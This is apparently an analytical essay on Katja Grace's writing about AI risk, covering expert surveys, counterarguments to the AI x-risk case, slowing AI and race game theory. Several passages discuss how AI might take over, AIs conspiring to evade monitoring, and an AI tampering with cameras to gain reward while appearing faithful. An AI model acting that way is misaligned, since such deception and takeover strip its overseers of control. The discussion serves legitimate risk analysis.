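The survey that made AI Impacts widely known shows both the project's method and how much it still resembled Grace's blogging. Grace and four co-authors wrote to researchers who had presented work at two large machine learning conferences in 2015, and about a fifth replied. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. For a question about automating every occupation, the figure was about 120 years. The two questions seemed basically equivalent to Grace, and she told Filan that such gaps should undermine our confidence in the answers quite a lot. *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that she had already argued that the forecasts were only weak evidence.

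The wording of the question also had a smaller effect. People gave earlier dates when asked for the year by which something would be 50 per cent likely than when asked how likely it was by a given year. Grace guessed, in what she called speculation, that people like to give low probabilities and that it feels odd to answer "the year 3000".

AI Impacts surveyed the field again in 2023 and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Tom Adamczewski later reanalysed the data for the project with improved methods.

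By then the division between the two sites had become less clear. The AI Impacts copy of *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) is dated 31 August, and a forum copy lists the AI Impacts blog as its source. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) was on the AI Impacts site on 22 December and on Substack by the next day. Less than three weeks later, Grace (2023) cross-posted an essay in the other direction, from World Spirit Sock Puppet to the AI Impacts blog, about why humans don't trade with ants. All three essays are in the first person, as her writing on her own blogs had always been. Surveys and reference pages still go on AI Impacts and thoughts on television on the personal blog, but essays on AI risk can appear on either site and have often appeared on both.

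Other people also began to introduce Grace differently. The Lifeboat Foundation's early biography links to an interview with "Meteuphoric's Katja Grace" about organ markets and self-delusion. In June 2023, the host of Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* introduced her as the person who runs AI Impacts and added that she blogs. *The New Yorker*'s profile *OK DOOMER* quotes her describing her job as "thinking about whether A.I. will destroy the world". In September 2024, TIME named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI.

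### How many of the posts are about AI

The new site carried writing on AI almost from the start. TYPE III AUDIO, a service that collects recordings of talks and essays, lists *Misalignment and misuse: whose values are manifest?* with the date 13 November 2020, 19 days after the announcement. An essay on whether AI systems will tend to develop goals followed in March. Grace's work on AI predates the new site. AI Impacts was about six years old by then, and Meteuphoric had dealt with AI long before, in posts such as *SIA says AI is no big threat* and *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters*, the latter published on 5 November 2010.

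Grace's Substack archive lists twelve posts from May 2024 to June 2025. The table sorts them roughly, using their titles and subtitles. The exception is *Winning the power to lose*, subtitled "The doomed dog's victory", which is sorted by its subject, people who want AI to advance faster.

| Subject | Number | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| AI: essays for the blog | 2 | *What if a tech company forced you to move to NYC?*; *Winning the power to lose* |
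| AI: notices of podcasts | 2 | one on the Center for AI Policy's podcast; one on three other shows |
| AI: from the AI Impacts blog | 1 | *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* |
| Social life and money | 3 | *Secondary forces of debt*; *Association taxes are collusion subsidies*; *What is my Facebook feed about?* |
| Mind and feeling | 2 | *Is suffering like shit?*; *Mental software updates* |
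| Film, television and stage | 2 | *Twin Peaks: under the air*; *'Wicked': thoughts* |

Five of the twelve posts concern AI, but only two of the remaining nine do if the podcast notices and the piece from AI Impacts are excluded. Most of what Grace wrote specifically for her own blog in those thirteen months was about subjects that had always interested her, and the last three posts on the list don't concern AI.

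Seven of the twelve posts date from May and June 2024, but that busy period doesn't seem to have distorted the result, because three of those seven are about AI and so are two of the other five. The list covers only the Substack edition, so it may omit posts that Grace published only on the independent site or filed under one of the older names.

There is no comparable list for the early years, only the eight titles in the Lifeboat biography. They cover topics such as conformity, free will, investment and the rationalizing of evidence, and none is about AI. If the five AI posts were scattered at random among these eight and the later twelve, all five would land in the later group only about one time in twenty. That would be decent evidence of a change if the eight were a fair sample, but somebody chose them for a biography and left out both of the 2010 posts on AI. The true early share of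 AI posts was therefore above zero. Measuring it would require a year-by-year count of the whole WordPress archive, counting each cross-posted essay once.

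## The essays on AI risk, 2022 to 2026

By 2022, people who worried about AI shared a standard argument for existential risk, but many knew it mainly from conversation. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published that August, Grace wrote the argument down and listed the holes she saw in it. The argument is that AI systems more capable than any human will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe, and that the future will probably be bad because such systems could take control of it from humans. For nearly every hole, she described what the world might look like if the hole mattered.

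### Whether AI will pursue goals, and which ones

People give three reasons to expect AI systems to have goals: systems that pursue goals are useful, training may produce them by accident, and a system with inconsistent preferences has some reason to make itself more consistent. Grace doubts that these reasons all concern the same kind of system. The dangerous kind is a utility maximizer, which always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of outcomes. More resources would help it score higher on almost any such measure. For example, someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could settle for red cubes, but they would still compete for energy.

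Grace imagines a useful machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could keep a house tidy without ever looking for a strange new way to do so. Buyers might prefer it, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. A system with inconsistent preferences also may not become more consistent by correcting itself. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to like them equally, its preferences are still circular.

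Van der Merwe and Stafforini covered the essay in their newsletter, Future Matters, and referred readers to a response by Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein. Jenner and Treutlein call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings something about, a definition that avoids talk of maximizers. The difficulty of the goal then becomes the important factor. Driving from A to B requires no strange plans. But nobody has managed to prevent all disease, so a system that did it would have to find methods that humans have missed, and many of those involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes goals harder. For example, once one party has a powerful AI placing its election advertisements, the other party needs something better.

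This closes the gap only for very hard tasks. Most of the economy could still run on AI systems with Grace's tidy reflexes, but that would help little if one very ambitious system were enough to cause a disaster. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people won't knowingly build AI that turns out badly, but they expect trouble because the warning signs may come too late, or because a safety method may work well up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail.

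One of the benign futures in Grace's 2022 essay is already out of date. In it, demand was mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turn an input into an output without trying to change the world. By April 2026, she was describing people scrambling to turn AI into agents. She thought this made economic sense because an agent is worth much more than a tool that someone has to use.

The claim that an AI's goals will be bad rests partly on Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile. He argues that if a description of what humans want leaves out one thing, such as their dislike of boredom, the ideal future it describes might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace answers that a face is fragile in the same way, since it looks wrong without a nose. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but programs that learn from many photographs produce normal-looking faces. An AI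 that learned her values that well might carry them out better than she does. She also argues that human values vary, so an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse than a stranger in charge.

Jenner and Treutlein distinguish two kinds of small error in their reply. Let U be what we value and U′ what the AI pursues. If the two never differ by more than ε in any situation, the outcome the AI likes best is at most 2ε worse than the one we like best. But U′ could instead match U almost everywhere and differ from it enormously in a few places, and a capable system will find those places. For example, if human judges reward an AI when its cameras show that all is well, it can get the full reward by tampering with the cameras. Similarly, searching for the image that a face-recognition program scores as most face-like doesn't produce a face.

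A LessWrong reader objected that nobody uses image generators that way, and that the most typical output of one is an ordinary human face. Others answered that the most typical essay is no use to someone who wants a superb one. Grace's analogy holds for AI systems that imitate people, but is much weaker for systems that search for whatever wins the most approval.

Grace also pointed out that only long-term goals give a system much reason to take over the world. Someone trying to win a timed chess game, for example, should not stop to accumulate resources. Jenner and Treutlein think goals that extend only a few years ahead are dangerous enough, because they expect an AI able to seize power could do it within a year. Whether they are right depends on how easy it would be to seize power.

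### Whether it could take over

Grace argues that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and coordination, and very little from any one person's intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, an exceptionally gifted mathematician. A machine slightly cleverer than a person should therefore not be able to outdo a whole society.

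Several of her other points are also about quantities. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, which is far from domination, and elephants don't rule gnats despite being more intelligent. Some tasks leave little room for improvement; forks, for example, are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be. Humans will have AI tools of their own, so the standard a rogue system has to beat keeps rising. Employers may distrust AI systems whose values they cannot check, and if humans own the systems, they will collect the wages. Grace would like some good romance, and owning the universe might help, but she thinks trying to take it over would be a laughable way to find any.

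Jenner and Treutlein largely set these points aside by arguing that people will keep building stronger systems until one can overpower humanity, not that the first slightly superhuman system will. A LessWrong commenter argued that if groups of humans beat lone humans, there will eventually be groups of AIs, perhaps trillions of them. These replies turn the points about Alice, von Neumann and most of the forks into reasons to expect a later takeover rather than none.

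But a delay could change the outcome, as Grace had said, because people would gain experience of controlling AI while it was still weak. Another reader pressed Jenner and Treutlein on this, arguing that a modern soldier is far more dangerous than one with a sword but still can't take over even a small city alone, because everyone else's weapons improved too. The reader added that if people get better at controlling AI and use some systems to watch the others, a takeover might require the AIs to conspire, which is hard to organize. One of the two conceded that their response had not addressed this well. He described another route to disaster, in which humans still own everything on paper but find it harder and harder to get what they want.

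The replies considerably narrow the gaps about goals and values but leave this one fairly wide. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* examines the three claims in turn and disagrees. Its author considers all of them likely, but accepts that a change of mind about any one would alter the overall assessment.

### Corporations and governments

At the end of the essay, Grace repeats the whole argument with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do far more than any individual. Yet few people expect them to end the world. There may be good reasons for that: corporations consist of humans, are not clever enough, or are too disorganized. If so, Grace says, the argument about AI needs to include those reasons.

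Jenner and Treutlein point out that a corporation contains a tiny share of humanity, that its members only partly agree, and that it cannot increase its abilities as far as software can. These differences from AI are sensible, but they are additions to the argument, which is what Grace had asked for.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* disputes the choice of corporations as the example. If the most powerful AI systems carry the most risk, the fair comparison is with the most powerful human organizations, and governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have also seized enormous power and brought disaster on millions. The author concludes only that the record of governments does not clearly count against the AI argument, not that the argument is sound. A LessWrong commenter went further, saying that corporations are now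 proving dangerous because they are the ones building AI fastest. On this view, a warning five hundred years ago that corporations would eventually endanger life on Earth would now look fairly accurate.

In an interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini, Grace said the comparison showed that the argument was insufficient, not that nothing bad would happen. She put the probability of doom from AI at 7 per cent when she multiplied out the steps, and perhaps 10 per cent when she simply guessed, though she worried that the earlier figure had influenced the guess. She had become more worried since 2009, less because of new arguments than because AI was advancing faster than she had expected. In the essay, she calls the risk "a reasonable concern" and says she cannot see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

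Grace had written the list partly to prepare for reference pages on the arguments. In August 2024 AI Impacts published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, with a short summary of each argument, some counterarguments, the names of people who had discussed it favourably, and polls on which arguments were most compelling.

### Why not slow down?

In December 2022, Grace asked why so few people had considered reducing the risk by slowing down AI. *Let's think about slowing down AI* opens with an imaginary conversation in which some people decide to prevent an AI catastrophe by designing a godlike, perfectly good machine. After fifteen years they give up. When somebody then suggests stopping the dangerous machine from being built, they dismiss the idea as delusional because it would mean coordinating lots of people. Grace criticises this as a double standard, since people were enthusiastic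 about tackling a huge technical problem but avoided discussing a political one that might be about as hard.

Grace uses "slowing down AI" to mean less progress in general, a shift from riskier to safer research, or a halt to particular kinds of work until there is strong reason to think them safe. She then goes through the reasons people had given her for dismissing the idea.

Several cases show that technology is not inevitable and that economic pressure is weaker than people think. The United States Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide. Concern about safety or ethics has also held back nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning. Valuable technologies can be delayed even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed what mould does to bacteria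 in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. AI is harder to hold back than most of these technologies, because a new model can earn money almost at once, whereas a country that allowed genetic enhancement would wait twenty years for the benefit.

Grace argues that the world can coordinate to avoid building dangerous AI without a world government. People avoid eating sand because it is in almost nobody's interest, and they avoid Victorian dress, which many find beautiful, because wearing it would be weird. If AI is as dangerous as the pessimists believe, good information may persuade many people not to build it, and stigma or similar laws in many countries could deter others.

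Some people object that asking for caution would betray their friends in the AI companies. Grace replies that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and have no right to endanger it. She says the worry should be called "we might get punished" rather than "defection", because "defection" implies that the people asking for caution are doing something wrong.

Grace thinks people can be convinced that AI is dangerous, though she says she isn't very confident. Half of the machine learning researchers AI Impacts had surveyed already put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent or more. Strangers have been receptive too. A make-up artist at Sephora gave her an extended rant about the dangers of AI, and a driver in Santiago agreed excitedly and showed her the copy of *Homo Deus* open on his front seat. These anecdotes are weak evidence about the wider public.

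*Delay would be short, and regulators are ignorant.* One year's delay gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to be useful. Ignorant regulators slow things down every day without meaning to, since obstructing something takes much less understanding than making it work. This answer is too quick, because a clumsy rule could slow the careful companies and leave the reckless ones alone. We could expect it to slow AI "on net" without knowing which companies would be ahead afterwards.

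Grace leaves one argument open, that fast progress now is safer because it avoids sudden jumps later. Some of her critics on the forums made a version of it. Computers keep improving during a pause in AI research, so progress may jump when the research resumes, giving people less time to react.

Carl Shulman objected, as van der Merwe and Stafforini report, that governments and the public did not yet support even modest safety measures, so asking for such a costly one was like climate activists in 1950 demanding an immediate ban on cars. This is a good argument against starting with a moratorium, but it has less force against the milder items on Grace's list, such as companies agreeing in advance when they would pause. Another reader thought that those items had too little in common to share a name, and that some of them weren't really about slowing AI down.

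Grace concludes that she could go either way on near-term efforts to slow AI, but she tentatively favours them. She says people should at least think about the idea, and many did. A LessWrong reviewer later judged the essay very influential and said that slowing AI had become a much more common goal around the time it appeared, though the reviewer thought events had partly justified an early hesitation about the strategy. As of late 2026 the idea is no longer taboo, but the leading companies are still releasing stronger models, usually on the grounds that somebody worse would otherwise get there first.

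### Is it a race?

That defence assumes an arms race. Grace tests the assumption with three simple games between two players, who each choose whether to build. A player who builds gives up 1 unit. In an arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. In what she calls a suicide race, everyone loses 10 if anybody builds. In the third game, either result is equally likely. The table shows your average payoff.

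| | Arms race | Suicide race | Even chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only your rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, a player should build regardless of what their rival does. In the suicide race, a player should never build. When building carries a 50% chance of doom, a player should do whatever their rival will do. Two players who trusted each other could therefore both stop, and neither would have a reason to cheat.

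The game changes when d, the chance of doom, reaches 45 per cent, because building alone brings 9 − 20d and pays only below that point. At Grace's own figure of 7 per cent, her numbers make the game an ordinary arms race. She says the numbers are made up, and that extinction is worse than the value she gave it. With the other numbers unchanged, a 7 per cent risk would make building alone a mistake only if extinction were a loss of more than about 119 units, or twelve times as bad as losing everything to a rival. Plenty of people would say extinction is at least that bad.

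Once your rival is building, though, the badness of extinction no longer affects the decision, and you should build too unless d is above 90 per cent. This is because a second builder adds no danger in the game. In reality, a second builder probably makes both sides hurry, which is much of what people fear.

A more detailed model of Grace's lets each side divide its effort between speed and safety. In one example, an AI built without safety work has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and a further 7 per cent chance of permanently locking in a mediocre outcome. Your rival puts everything into speed. If you do the same, each of you has an even chance of winning. If you put everything into safety, you will certainly lose, but your work takes your rival halfway to full safety. Your rival also has a 5 per cent chance of making poor use of a safe AI. Under the model, safety is the better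 choice, even though these conditions seem to favour racing.

A rough calculation counts utopia as 1 and doom as 0, and assumes that getting halfway to safety means an even chance of a safe AI. Racing is then worth about 0.86 and safety work about 0.90. Safety work loses this advantage if the rival would spoil a safe AI one time in seven instead of one time in twenty. The choice therefore depends a good deal on how much you distrust the other side. Grace's imagined argument with her friends reaches the same point before she breaks it off, saying that she is going to need paper.

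In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) told a general audience that the winner of the AI race might be the AI. In *Winning the power to lose* (November 2024), she challenged people who want AI to advance faster. A LessWrong reader replied that some of them accept the danger and race anyway, because they think the future will go better if their own country builds superintelligence than if an adversary does. The reader thought the disagreement was mostly about facts, in particular how dystopian the adversary's future would be.

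Meanwhile the AI race became a political slogan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after President Trump's inauguration, telling him that America must win the AI war. *Against racing to AGI* answers such appeals on grounds of national self-interest, arguing that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and questioning whether the winner would dominate the losers.

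Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, admits that her point is hard to get across, since the companies say they are racing and plainly are. She answers that people can play chess furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, so the companies' behaviour doesn't show what is in their interest. She compares the race to cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each afraid that an enemy will get its horse in first, and none knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because a city that was 93 per cent sure of treasure might reasonably haul its horse in.

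### More thinking and new agents

In the 2022 interview with van der Merwe and Stafforini, Grace suggested measuring the problem by how much new thinking AI would bring, how much of it would serve goals at all, and how much of that would serve goals people would rather avoid. She developed the idea in a 2023 talk, then turned it into the April 2026 essay *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*.

Grace starts from the supply of thinking, much as an economist might. Until recently, useful thinking came almost entirely from human brains, so it was slow to increase and expensive to use. Humans had been gathering thoughts where they grew wild, and are now building factories for them. The other change concerns who does the thinking. A "guy", in her usage, is anything with interests of its own that acts in the world to advance them. Each change has two parts:

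| | How much or how many | Of what kind |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Far more of it, and far cheaper | Much less evenly shared, because it no longer comes one brain to a person |
| Guys | Vast numbers, which people can create at will | Alien minds, with values nobody knows |

People now keep some of their thinking for themselves, if only because it is hard to sell all of it, and they use it to negotiate and to work out their political interests. Both will be harder when the other side can buy any amount of thinking. Previously, humans could make new guys only by having children, who at least resembled their parents. Dogs also count as guys, but they think too little to change much.

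Grace considers each of the four parts a big deal, but thinks none would probably threaten extinction by itself. A vast supply of cheap thinking sounds wonderful to her, and a less equal distribution of it sounds bad but not fatal. She sees the danger in all four happening together, because most of the new thinking seems likely to end up with the newcomers, whose values do not favour a long human future.

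The claim about single causes looks right, and her question from 2022 helps explain why. Suppose AI does ten times as much thinking as humanity, half of it belongs to agents, and 2 per cent of the agents' thinking serves goals people would oppose. Hostile thinking then amounts to a tenth of all human thinking. If AI's total grew another tenfold, hostile thinking would equal all human thinking. But if any of the three numbers is close to zero, so is the result. A few alien minds with little thinking power are no more dangerous than unfriendly dogs, and if AI does a vast amount of thinking but includes no hostile agents, there is nobody to turn that thinking against us.

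Other humans could still be a threat. One of the AI Impacts arguments of 2024 is that people who agree well enough today might, given much more power, choose futures that others would find catastrophic. This requires only abundant thinking with a few owners. Humanity might lose most of its prospects without anyone being killed, so this isn't quite a counterexample to a claim about extinction, but it does make the top row of the table more dangerous than Grace suggests. The number of new guys may matter less than the other parts, because one hostile system with enough thinking at its disposal would be as bad as many.

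Grace's case for the combination has two weaknesses. She first says that nobody knows what the new guys' values are, or how different from ours, but a few paragraphs later says that they are not conducive to human flourishing. Not knowing their values isn't enough to support that conclusion, and she had previously argued that systems trained on human examples might end up with values quite close to human ones. She also assumes that the new guys will control most of the new thinking. In 2022 she had expected humans to own the systems and sell what they produced, with an AI gaining influence only at the margins, for example by slipping a little of its own agenda into the advertisements it wrote. An agent that spends nearly all its time faithfully doing assigned work has very little control over what its thinking is used for. Jenner and Treutlein's example of the cameras shows why it is hard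 to tell whether agents will work faithfully, since an agent that only appears faithful would be rated just as highly.
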